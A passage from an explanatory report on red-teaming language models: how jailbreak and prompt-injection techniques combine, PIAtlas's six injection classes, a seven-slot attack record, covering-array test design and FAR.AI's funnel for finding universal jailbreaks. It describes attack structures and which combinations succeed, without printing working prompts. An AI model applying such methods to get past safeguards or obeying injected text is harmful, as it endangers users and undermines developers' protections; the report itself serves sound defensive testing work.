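One member of the pair succeeded in 31.1% of the combinations that included it, or 19 of about 61. Without its partner, it succeeded in 13 of 41 conversations (32%), about the same rate as in the 20 conversations that used both (30%). Two other techniques did about as well alone, with 12 successes in 41 conversations and 12 in 36. The data don't show a joint effect, but 20 conversations are too few to rule one out, because the pair's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

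Successful and failed attacks both used an average of about 1.9 technique families per conversation. The successful ones had 311 family labels across 166 conversations, and the failed ones had 1,985 across 1,037. These counts exclude conversations with no technique and those that relied on automated strings.

Even this comparison is ambiguous, because the team labelled whole conversations. If a student's first technique failed and they tried another in the next message, the conversation would carry both labels even though no single prompt combined them. This would add labels to long, unsuccessful conversations and could hide a real benefit of combining techniques. To study combinations properly, labellers would need to record which message each technique appeared in.

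### Six classes of prompt injection

The largest labelled collection covers prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets and removed exact duplicates, which reduced 868,374 records to 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 8,663 templates with their taxonomy, PIAtlas. Of these, 4,663 came from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 came from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people tried to hijack an email assistant protected by several defences.

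The six classes come from asking what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply if the request itself stays fixed. In this account, the model makes six decisions: it reads the text, works out where it came from, ranks it against its other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, considers the situation, and chooses a form of response. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives a class.

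| Class | What the attacker changes | Share of benchmark templates | Share of competition templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | 5.4% | 68.7% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 13.6% | 4.3% |
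| Output coercion | The form of the response | 8.4% | 11.8% |

The six decisions simplify how models behave, and Damianakis and Psounis call the classes a heuristic approximation. To check the classes, they compared them with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. Of these, 779 fitted at least one class and 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reached the model. None required a seventh class. However, they did the comparison themselves, and they concede that one could reasonably merge social engineering with scenario framing, which would leave five classes.

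The labels are good enough to count pairs of classes but less reliable for pairs of techniques. On the 300 templates that one author also labelled, Claude's labels exactly matched the author's set of classes 87% of the time, but the set of techniques only 56% of the time.

### Which classes appear together

The median benchmark template combines two classes. Damianakis and Psounis list the frequent pairs and describe them as a small menu from which a red team could choose combinations. But a pair can be frequent merely because both of its classes are. If classes A and B were unrelated, the expected number of templates containing both would be

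n_A × n_B / N,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of templates with each class and N is the total, 4,663. The table compares this number with the actual count for the five frequent pairs and one rarer pair.

| Pair | Templates | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation + structural spoofing | 1,633 | 1,633 |
| Instruction manipulation + social engineering | 1,360 | 1,365 |
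| Instruction manipulation + scenario framing | 626 | 629 |
| Social engineering + scenario framing | 482 | 187 |
| Structural spoofing + social engineering | 428 | 486 |
| Scenario framing + output coercion | 75 | 53 |

The three largest counts are not evidence of attackers' preferences, because instruction manipulation appears alongside every other class by definition. Every injection gives an instruction, and the labelling rules count even a plain command as instruction manipulation. Structural spoofing and social engineering appear together slightly less often than expected by chance.

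Social engineering and scenario framing are the only pair that appears together much more often than expected, in 482 templates, or 2.6 times the expected number. Most of these come from BrowseSafe, a benchmark of attacks on AI web browsers. Of its 1,079 templates, 82% use social engineering and 51% use scenario framing, so at least 33% (82 + 51 − 100), or about 350, must use both. Chance alone would produce about 450 within BrowseSafe. The pair may be common overall just because BrowseSafe uses both techniques often and most other benchmarks rarely use scenario framing.

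About 77% of the competition templates combine three or more classes, compared with 23% of the benchmark templates. At least 44% of the competition templates must combine structural spoofing with obfuscation (75.6 + 68.7 − 100), or about 39% after correcting for labelling errors. At most 5.4% of the benchmark templates can combine the two, because obfuscation is rare there.

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers facing a live defence favour methods that benchmarks neglect. This is plausible, since the contestants had to get past filters, but the evidence comes from one competition with one kind of target. The sample also over-represents submissions that got the assistant to use its email tool, so it may overstate how often contestants used the more effective methods.

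### Counting coverage in classes

Based on these findings, Damianakis and Psounis propose measuring a red team's coverage by how many classes it has tried rather than how many prompts it has sent. A team would try each of the six classes, vary the wording within each, and then combine classes that often appear together. Damianakis and Psounis call this "a design implication, not a demonstrated speed-up", and say that testing it would require comparing a search guided by the classes with an unguided one. In their early experiments, an attacker guided by the taxonomy often succeeded, but they report no unguided attacker for comparison.

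Counting classes would expose large gaps, such as InjecAgent's use of only two of the six, but it is a weak test of whether a team has tried combinations. Some templates contain five classes, so a team could use all six in two prompts. When Damianakis and Psounis score benchmarks, they count a class as covered if at least 5% of the templates contain it, which means one template in a set of 20. They recommend several distinct templates per class, but a team that followed this advice could still cover all six classes without trying most of the 15 possible pairs.

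### Describing an attack as a set of slots

McHugh, of the security company Preamble, proposes a more structured record. Instead of listing the techniques in a prompt injection, an analyst fills in seven slots, each for a different job that some part of the attack does:

1. The carrier is the innocent-looking content that holds the attack, such as a CV or a bug report.
2. The delivery vector is how the attack reaches the model: directly from the user, or through material the model retrieves.
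3. Concealment hides the text from people or filters.
4. The context-break makes the model treat what follows as a new instruction.
5. Privilege escalation either overcomes the model's refusal training or misuses permissions that it already has.
6. The payload is what the attacker wants done.
7. The return channel is how the results get back to the attacker.

Some slots can be empty, and one piece of text can fill two slots. Switching language, for example, can both hide an instruction and separate it from the text before it. The completed record is a tuple, an ordered list with one entry per slot. For EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the tuple includes an email as the carrier, indirect delivery, misuse of existing permissions and the theft of secrets. Two attacks can have the same tuple even if they have no words in common.

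A set of slots defines combinations that nobody has recorded, whereas a list of techniques shows only what attackers have used. McHugh suggests treating the unrecorded combinations as hypotheses for red teams to test, and changing one slot at a time while keeping the attacker's objective fixed. In McHugh's example schema, four of the slots have short lists of options: two for delivery, four for privilege escalation, six for the payload and seven for the return channel. These four slots alone give 2 × 4 × 6 × 7 = 336 combinations, and McHugh fills in the record for only four real cases.

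Some of the 336 combinations make no sense, such as stealing data with no way to get it out, so a team would have to remove these before calculating coverage. The schema would also need changing for jailbreaks, because none of its six payload types is a request for harmful text. McHugh's own jailbreak example gives its payload as "harmful completion", which isn't one of the six.

McHugh gives rules for deciding which slot a piece of text belongs in but reports no test of whether analysts agree, and expects them to differ over where one objective ends and the next begins. McHugh also leaves the link between slots and success rates for future work. So the tuples are a systematic way to generate tests, but there is no evidence yet that two teams would fill them in the same way, or that an untried tuple is more likely to work than any other untried attack.

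### Why techniques appear together

Attackers may combine two techniques because the pair works, because they copied it from someone else, or because it suits the task or target. Labelling can also create pairs artificially, for example when every injection also counts as instruction manipulation. The Sapienza taxonomy has this problem to a lesser degree, because a few of its techniques overlap with a second family by definition.

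The fact that a pair of techniques is common is weak evidence that it works, because most recorded attacks failed. In LLMail-Inject, only 1.4% of the 148,514 distinct submissions achieved their objective. Contestants could learn from how the assistant responded, so they may have moved towards combinations that got past at least some of the defences. But to show that two techniques help each other, researchers need to test them separately and together.

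The evidence of copying is clearer. Some of the Sapienza students used ready-made prompts that combined several techniques, and each reuse adds to the count for every pair of techniques in the prompt. Benchmark designers reuse text too. Agent Security Bench's 2,000 templates are five fixed wrappers, each filled with 400 different tool names. Two of those wrappers account for 800 of the 1,633 templates that pair instruction manipulation with structural spoofing. Removing exact duplicates doesn't remove these templates, because those that share a wrapper have different tool names.

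The target also matters. Only 10% of the Sapienza conversations used any encoding or obfuscation. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking safeguards in real use, and 19 of the 28 (68%) use ciphers. The researchers chose the 28 for variety, so 68% isn't an estimate of how often experts use ciphers. But the gap is large, and the targets may explain part of it, since a model as small as Minerva-7B may be unable to decode a cipher.

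Red teams could help separate these explanations by recording who wrote each attack, where any borrowed text came from, and what the task and target were. They could then count people instead of prompts. In the Sapienza challenge, for example, 36 of the 48 students tried presenting a request in a harmless context, so that technique's popularity wasn't due to a few enthusiasts. The Sapienza team doesn't report how many students used each pair of techniques.

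A red team that tests only observed pairs will repeat the habits of whoever supplied the data. The five frequent pairs in the benchmark templates are a third of the 15 possible pairs, and none of them includes obfuscation or output coercion. A team that tested only those five would never combine structural spoofing with obfuscation, as at least 44% of the competition templates do. A team that relied on the competition templates instead would rarely try scenario framing. Observed pairs are still a sensible place to start, since people are known to use them, but a pair's absence from the data is not evidence that a model can resist it.

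## What combinatorial test design guarantees and what it assumes

A red team can choose its combinations by rule instead of relying on the ones other people usually use. Combinatorial testing, which software engineers have developed since the 1980s, selects a small set of tests that together contain every pair of options, or every triple. This coverage is mathematically guaranteed for any list of options. But to draw conclusions about a system's failures, testers also have to make assumptions about the system, and language models fit those assumptions less well than ordinary programs do.

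### Factors, levels and covering arrays

Testers first describe every test as a fixed set of choices. Each choice is a factor, and the options for it are its levels. In a jailbreak test, the persona could be one factor, with "none" and two types of persona as its levels. The encoding could be another factor.

Suppose there are four factors, W, X, Y and Z, each with levels 0, 1 and 2. That gives 3^4 = 81 possible tests. There are six ways to pick two of the factors, and any two have 3 × 3 = 9 settings, so there are 54 pairs to cover. One test contains six pairs, so a team needs at least nine tests to cover all 54. These nine are enough:

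| Test | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The table has one row for each of the nine settings of W and X. In each row, Y is the remainder when W + X is divided by 3, and Z is the remainder when W + 2X is divided by 3. The values in any two columns determine the values in the other two, so no setting of two columns appears twice. Since two columns have only nine possible settings, the nine rows contain all of them.

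There are 4 × 27 = 108 triples, and each test contains four, so the nine tests cover only 36 of them, or 33%. If a model failed only when W = 0, X = 0 and Y = 1, it would pass every test, because the only test with W = 0 and X = 0 has Y = 0. Covering all 108 triples takes 27 tests. One way is to list the 27 settings of W, X and Y and set Z to the remainder when W + X + Y is divided by 3.

Nine tests chosen at random would cover about 65% of the pairs on average, since each test has a one in nine chance of containing a given pair and 1 − (8/9)^9 is about 0.65. They would also cover about 29% of the triples on average, almost as many as the designed table covers.

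The general name for such a table is a covering array. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing*, give a formal definition. Let there be n factors, and let V_i be the finite set of levels of factor i. A t-way covering array is a table with N rows and n columns in which

- column i contains only levels from V_i, and
- for any t columns k_1, …, k_t, the rows contain all |V_k1| × … × |V_kt| settings of those columns at least once, where |V| is the number of levels in V.

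The number t is the strength of the array. The nine tests above have strength 2 and the set of 27 has strength 3.

A set of tests that isn't a covering array can still have partial coverage, which can be calculated in more than one way. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with four tests of four on/off factors. The tests contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of settings, or 79%. But only two of the six pairs of factors appear in all four combinations of their settings, or 33%. A red team could report either number as its pairwise coverage.

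### How many tests it takes

The number of tests in a covering array is roughly proportional to v^t × log n, where v is the number of levels per factor. Extra factors are therefore cheap, while extra levels and higher strengths are expensive. These are the sizes that NIST's own array generator produced:

| Factors | Levels each | All combinations | Every pair | Every triple | Every set of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
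| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 10 | 20 | 42 |
| 10 | 4 | about 1 million | 30 | 151 | 657 |
| 25 | 4 | about 10^15 | 39 | 233 | 1,320 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 172 | 2,367 | 29,231 |

These arrays are not always the smallest possible. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows an array for ten on/off factors that covers every pair in six tests.

Random tests need more runs than a covering array to reach full coverage. With ten factors of four levels each, 30 random tests cover 86% of the pairs, and NIST's trial needed 145 to cover them all. Across the 20 configurations in the guide, random selection needed on average 3.9 times as many tests as the covering array to cover every pair, and 3.2 times as many to cover every set of four. But when there are many factors, a team that can accept slightly less than full coverage loses little by choosing tests at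 random. With 25 factors of four levels each, 1,320 random tests cover 99.4% of the sets of four. FAR.AI used random selection for part of its large sample of combinations on commercial models.

### Why ordinary software needs few factors

Covering every pair or triple is useful only if failures depend on only two or three factors. To check whether they do, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions it took to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. For example, if a microwave's controller crashes when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two.

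The 2010 guide combines these results with those from other kinds of software. The table shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than the given number of factors. Researchers planted the errors in the collision avoidance system, and the others arose naturally.

| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
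| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Two factors were enough to cause most failures in every system, but the share ranged from 53% to 97%, so testing only pairs could miss almost half of the failures in one program and hardly any in another. No failure needed more than six factors, and SBA Research (2019) again found none above six after adding later data on databases, a web server and other software. Of 3,045 vulnerabilities that let an attacker crash or block a service, 93% needed only one factor and none needed more than three.

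If every failure in a system involves at most t factors, a t-way covering array will trigger them all, so running it is as good as running every combination. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say this holds only if the system's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and each factor has a small set of distinct values. They add that testers can never know t in advance and have to estimate it from similar systems. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes the approach as "effectively exhaustive" but warns that it can't guarantee finding every defect.

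The data probably understate how many factors some failures need. Researchers could only count conditions for failures that somebody had noticed and diagnosed, and a failure that depends on eight conditions would rarely occur. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software, only 109 had enough detail to include. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* (Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) found that bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to involve more factors. Those bugs are also the most likely to be missing from such records.

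A plausible reason for the pattern is that most branching statements, which determine what a program does next (for example, "if the pressure is below 10"), depend on very few variables. In 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software, 74.1% used a single variable and 98.2% used three or fewer. A language model's refusals come instead from calculations in which every word of the prompt can play a part. Jailbreaks may still need few techniques, but the figures for ordinary software are poor evidence that they do.

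### A fixed list of levels

A covering array can only include the levels listed for each factor. When a factor has too many values to list, software testers divide the values into classes, test one value from each class, and assume that the rest behave the same way. That assumption often works for numbers, but it is much less safe for personas, because a model may resist one wording of a persona and not another.

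A team can include several wordings of each persona as separate levels. This weakens the assumption, but going from three levels to six raises the minimum number of tests from 9 to 36 for pairs and from 27 to 216 for triples. The guarantee still doesn't cover wordings nobody listed or techniques attackers invent later.

### Failures that repeat

A conventional program given the same input usually fails in the same way every time, so one run per test is enough. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. If a variant works 10% of the time, a single run will miss it 90% of the time.

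The obvious fix is to repeat each test. If a variant works 10% of the time, a team needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, because 29 is the smallest n for which 1 − 0.9^n is at least 0.95. If it works 1% of the time, the team needs 299. Running the nine tests 29 times each takes 261 runs, and testing several attacker goals multiplies that total by the number of goals.

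Repeating the same few tests may be a poor use of those runs. With 243 runs, the team could instead try all 81 combinations three times. Each pair appears in nine combinations, so it would get 27 runs, nearly as many as before, and every triple would get nine. This works as well as plain repetition only if the other two factors don't affect how well the pair works, but it would also reveal some of the cases where they do.

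### Failures caused by few factors

Combinatorial testing works in ordinary software largely because a failure usually depends on a few specific conditions. A jailbreak could instead depend on many small effects adding up. Suppose each of five techniques makes a model slightly more willing to comply, but it complies only when all five are combined. An array of strength 4 or lower is not guaranteed to include that combination. Such accumulation would also be consistent with the hypothesis that combined techniques succeed by taking the prompt further from the model's safety training.

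A team can increase the strength, but each increase of one multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of levels. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that covering every set of four factors in a system with 20 factors of ten levels each would take about 20,000 tests. That many tests was feasible for automated software testing in 2004 and is feasible for language models today, but repeating each test and covering several attacker goals could easily raise the total to millions of runs.

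A better solution would be to measure how many techniques jailbreaks need. Researchers could take successful jailbreaks that combine several techniques and remove one technique at a time until the attack stopped working. Factorial experiments, which test techniques separately and together, provide some of the same information.

### Components that mask one another

A test contributes to coverage only if each of its components can take effect. Suppose a filter blocks every prompt in which Z = 0. Three of the nine tests then never reach the model. Those three contain nine of the 27 pairs among W, X and Y, and no other test contains those nine. A third of the pairs that don't involve Z therefore go untested, although the pairwise coverage calculated from the list of planned tests is still 100%.

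The team can fix this by rerunning the three blocked tests with another level of Z, provided it can tell that a filter stopped the prompts. Someone testing a commercial chatbot from outside may see the same refusal whether a filter or the model produced it.

Successes can mask each other too. If W = 0 alone is enough to break the model, all three tests that include it will succeed and appear to confirm 18 different pairs. To identify the cause, the team has to change one factor at a time in each successful test, which takes at least four more variants per test.

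The nine-test array is especially prone to masking if level 0 means that a technique is absent. Test 1 is then a plain harmful request, which is a useful control, but each of the other eight tests combines exactly three techniques. Every pair of techniques therefore appears only alongside a third, which might block the pair's effect or be the real cause of a success. The team would need to test single techniques and pairs separately to learn what each contributes.

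### Tests that stay valid when combined

Some combinations don't make sense. In FAR.AI's scheme, for example, a variant can have at most one transformation. Wu and colleagues call such a restriction a constraint. They distinguish hard constraints, which exclude tests that can't run, from soft ones, which exclude tests that aren't worth running.

Deleting invalid tests from a finished array can leave valid pairs untested. Wu and colleagues give the example of a word processor with five text settings: style, underlining, underline colour, superscript and subscript. These settings have 72 combinations, and nine tests cover every pair of values. But text can't be superscript and subscript at once, and three of the nine tests switch both on. Deleting those three leaves 13 of the 56 valid pairs untested, including italic text with a red underline.

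A constrained covering array avoids this problem by covering every valid setting of t factors using only valid tests. Serra and colleagues explain that the smallest pairwise array for on/off factors is easy to calculate, but finding it becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, which means that no known efficient method always works. In practice, testers use approximate methods and accept a few extra tests.

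Constraints can also imply other constraints that nobody wrote down. If bold text in the word processor had to be superscript, it could never be subscript, even though no rule explicitly forbids the combination. A tester who overlooked this would count bold subscript as a coverage gap, but no valid test could fill it.

The harder problem with jailbreaks is knowing which combinations are valid. Wu and colleagues warn that invalid software tests sometimes run anyway and give results that look like real failures. With jailbreaks, a team is more likely to make the opposite mistake and record a model's confusion as resistance, as could have happened in the MLCommons benchmark. One remedy is to run each combination with a harmless request first and count its pairs as covered only if the model answers correctly. This requires at least one more run per variant.

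This problem is easy to overlook because covering arrays need so few tests. By the formula that Serra and colleagues give, 12 tests are enough to cover every pair among up to 462 on/off factors, more than the 316 types of jailbreak in the Palo Alto catalogue. But the efficient arrays switch each factor on in half of the tests, so the average prompt would combine 158 types of jailbreak. A more realistic design has a few slots, each holding one technique from a list of alternatives. It takes more tests, but a person could write the prompts and a model could follow them.

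### What reduced test sets missed in visual question answering

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) ran both a reduced set of tests and the full set to measure how much the reduced set can miss. They tested whether a visual question answering model, which answers written questions about images, still answers correctly when both the image and the question are slightly damaged.

They damaged images in five ways, such as blurring, and questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 20 damaged versions of each image and 20 of each question, which made 400 combinations. They ran all of these, along with the undamaged originals, for 1,500 questions on four open models, collecting 2.6 million responses.

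Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, one of the models tested, answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and in all 40 versions with only one kind of damage. But it failed 28.7% of those questions under at least one of the 400 combinations of damage. Qwen3-VL failed 25.8% of the 658 questions that met the same condition. Each model failed only about 0.5% of the individual tests with combined damage, so the average failure rate showed little about how many questions were affected.

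Testing only the strongest damage still missed some failures. Among the questions that had also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, Wan and Wang found that 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed at some weaker combination. On one question, Qwen2.5-VL passed all 25 of the strongest tests and answered correctly with either a slightly blurred image or a slightly misspelled question alone, but changed its answer from "Black" to "Brown" when it got both. This happened partly because each strength was a separate edit, so the strongest version of a question didn't necessarily contain the misspellings in a weaker one. Similarly, a more elaborate jailbreak persona is a different text from a simple one and may fail where the simple one works.

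Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Pairwise covering arrays (average of 64) | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| Strongest damage first | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80.0% | 80.2% |

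The covering arrays had 100% pairwise coverage but missed more than two fifths of the affected questions. They did better than random selection, but even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer affected questions than simply trying the strongest damage first. The last method did much better, but it needs complete results from earlier models. Collecting those results from scratch would take more than 300,000 queries.

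Wan and Wang note that the coverage guarantee depends on how the factors are defined. Their arrays achieve full pairwise coverage of four factors: the type of image damage, the strength of image damage, the type of question damage, and the strength of question damage. This takes only 25 tests. If they had instead treated the damaged image as one factor with 20 levels and the damaged question as another, pairwise coverage would have required testing all 400 combinations.

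A red team can likewise treat the type of persona and its wording as two factors, or treat every worded persona as a level of a single factor. The first option needs far fewer tests, but the second ensures that every worded persona is tested with every level of the other factors. A claim of 100% pairwise coverage means little unless the team also publishes its factors and levels.

Wan and Wang reran every combined failure of the two Qwen models, and about 90% failed again, compared with fewer than 1% of similar tests that had originally passed. About one failure in ten did not recur even though the models were set to choose the most likely word every time, which removes deliberate randomness. Reviewers manually checked 71 of the least certain failures and upheld between 80% and 89% of them, depending on how strictly they treated disputed answers.

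The percentages probably don't apply to jailbreaks, because blur and typing errors are accidental damage rather than attacks, the models were small, and jailbreak techniques have no obvious scale of strength. But the experiment shows that a covering array can satisfy its guarantee and still be a worse choice than a method based on what has broken similar systems.

### Whether coverage predicts the faults found

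In ordinary software, test sets that contain a larger share of value combinations tend to find more faults. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared this share, or coverage, with fault detection for 295,624 test sets in 32 scenarios drawn from eight open-source projects. They conclude that coverage is a valid predictor of how well a test set detects faults, though other properties of the test set can substantially affect how well such measures work.

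*Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2014) found that the number of faults detected depends on how many factors the faults involve and how many values each factor has, as well as on coverage. In one comparison in the 2010 guide, pairwise arrays detected slightly fewer problems than the same number of random tests. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the random tests happened to contain more combinations of four and five factors. An array that covers pairs very efficiently has fewer tests, so it is less likely to contain a larger combination by chance.

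Researchers who test neural networks have also tried measuring coverage inside the model. The original measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold in at least one test. The idea came from conventional software testing, where engineers check which lines of a program their tests have run. Later versions divide each neuron's range of activity into sections, or count patterns among the most active neurons.

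In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) examined whether these measures could work for language models. They rejected several as impractical, including those that require finding each neuron's normal range across all the training data. Storing the internal activity for 8,000 queries, equivalent to about 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes.

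With the remaining measures, they found that jailbreaks and ordinary queries produced clearly different coverage. A detector based on this difference classified queries correctly 93.6% of the time on average. This helps spot attacks, but it doesn't show that a red team with higher neuron coverage will find more of them. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) had earlier found that raising neuron coverage in smaller networks didn't reliably improve defect detection, and Wan and Wang cite this as a reason to count failures directly. Measuring neuron coverage also requires access to the model's internals, which outside red teams rarely have.

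### Attacks written as programs

Covering arrays need a fixed number of slots, but attackers can apply techniques in any order and use the same one twice. *H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a language, h4rm3l, that allows for this by describing an attack as a short program that applies a series of text transformations. Each transformation takes a text and some settings and returns a new text, which becomes the input to the next. Applying transformations f, g and h in that order to a harmful request x produces the prompt h(g(f(x))).

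As in the MLCommons benchmark, the attack is separate from the request, but here the record also specifies how to rebuild the prompt exactly. Users can add their own transformations to the library.

Order matters because g(f(x)) is generally a different text from f(g(x)). For example, encoding a request and then placing it in a story leaves the story readable, while placing the request in the story first and then encoding the result encodes the story too. A table of slots would record both attacks as "story plus encoding". Repetition matters because f(f(x)) can differ from f(x), but a slot can only be filled or empty.

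The disadvantage is that the number of possible attacks has no natural limit. Ten techniques that are each present or absent have 1,024 combinations. Ten transformations that a program can use in any order and more than once give 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 programs of up to three steps and 111,110 of up to five. If the tester sets no maximum length, the set of programs is infinite, and any finite test campaign would cover 0% of it.

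To calculate a meaningful share, the team has to set a maximum program length. It could count all two-step programs, which number 100 for ten transformations, compared with only 45 unordered pairs of different transformations. This count still ignores each transformation's settings, some of which can be any text. One general transformation accepts computer code as its setting, so it can change a text in any way a program can. If the team counted this transformation as one component and marked it as covered after a single test, the coverage figure would be meaningless.

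A team could use slots to define the combinations over which it reports coverage, and a program to record exactly how each prompt was built. Another tester could then reproduce the prompts and check whether two attacks that fill the slots the same way really are the same.

### Arrays that cover orderings

Another type of covering array, the sequence covering array, covers the order of events. It is a set of tests that together include every possible order of any t events, with other events allowed in between. Two tests are always enough for pairs, because reversing the first test puts every pair in the opposite order. Kuhn and colleagues show that 14 tests cover all 720 ordered triples of ten events, while testing every complete ordering of those events would take more than 3.6 million tests.

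NIST developed the method for a real system in which people had to connect five devices to a laptop, start an application and run a scan. About 7,000 orders were valid and distinct, far too many to test by hand. The testers adapted a sequence covering array to the system's constraints, such as having to open the application before scanning, and produced 19 tests.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* applies the same idea to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The researchers used a sequence covering array to reorder the answer options in multiple-choice questions. With relatively few tests, they found many cases where the model was not robust to the reordering.

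For jailbreaks, the method suits conversations better than single prompts. A red team could treat each message as an event and test whether a claim of authority works better before or after a fictional scenario. In a single prompt, a test with ten events would combine ten techniques, which again risks producing text that the model can't parse. Each test in the standard arrays also uses every event exactly once, so the arrays don't cover attacks that repeat a technique.

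## Testing random and expert-chosen combinations on deployed models

A random sample of combinations can be used to estimate how common working attacks are among the untested ones, much as a poll of 1,000 voters can be used to estimate the views of a whole country. A covering array guarantees that certain combinations get tested but doesn't provide this estimate. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, used a random sample on four commercial models. It also included combinations chosen by an expert, so its results show how much the selection method matters.

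### The pool of combinations

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 primitives: 23 core strategies, 21 augmentations, 17 transformations and 6 follow-ups. They took most of the ideas from papers, code repositories and online forums, and devised a few themselves. They usually rewrote a technique instead of copying a public prompt, because developers tend to patch widely shared prompts.

A variant has one core strategy, any set of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. These rules would allow 23 × 2^21 × 18 × 7 combinations, or about 6 billion, counting "none" as one of the 18 transformation options and one of the 7 follow-up options. Timm and colleagues put the number of valid variants in the hundreds of millions (over 10^8), so other restrictions must exclude most of the 6 billion.

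A program drew 1,000 variants at random, dividing them evenly among the core strategies (about 43 each) and choosing everything else independently and uniformly. One experienced red-teamer wrote another 500, also divided evenly among the core strategies, using personas, encodings and follow-ups that tended to work in practice. The two pools together contain at most 0.0015% of the valid variants.

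The team tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, which were their developers' flagship models at the time. It accessed the models through the developers' own services, so the tests also covered the developers' filters.

### How the funnel worked

The team wrote 72 attacker goals for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are requests for technical information that is harmful in itself, and half are open statements of harmful intent. Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 goals and four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts, so the team tested in three stages instead and judged each variant separately for each model and domain.

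| Stage | Attacker goals per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first stage used 240,000 prompts, or 11% of the full number, and each later stage tested only the variants that had passed the previous one. A variant that passed the third stage had worked on at least 75% of the goals and counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

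The first stage rejects few good variants. A variant that works on 75% of goals scores below 4 out of 8 only 2.7% of the time. This stage is much worse at removing mediocre variants. One that works on half of the goals passes 64% of the time, so the later stages are necessary.

As a control, the team sent every goal to every model ten times with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one response that counted as a success on 15 of the 360 goals, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. Goals that the models would have answered anyway therefore can't explain the universal jailbreaks.

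### How the judges' errors affect the counts

Three automated judges, all based on the small model GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response. One rated how fully the model complied, another whether the response addressed the attacker's goal, and the third how much of the harmful content on a checklist it contained. A response had to pass all three, which is a stricter test than the older practice of checking whether it opens by agreeing to help. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave explains that models may now appear to comply while giving only harmless information.

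Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked the judges against 600 hand-labelled responses. The judges wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those rates applied to every variant, a variant that really worked on a share x of the goals would on average get a measured success rate of

0.764x + 0.023(1 − x).

This reaches 75% only when x is about 98%. In biology, where the judges missed a third of the successes and counted no failures as successes, even a perfect variant would average 67% and usually fail the final stage. Yet hundreds of variants passed, so the judges probably miss fewer successes from the best variants, perhaps because those responses are more complete. But the judges may well have rejected variants that really worked on 80% or 90% of the goals. Timm and colleagues accept that their tests may have produced more jailbreaks than they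 counted.

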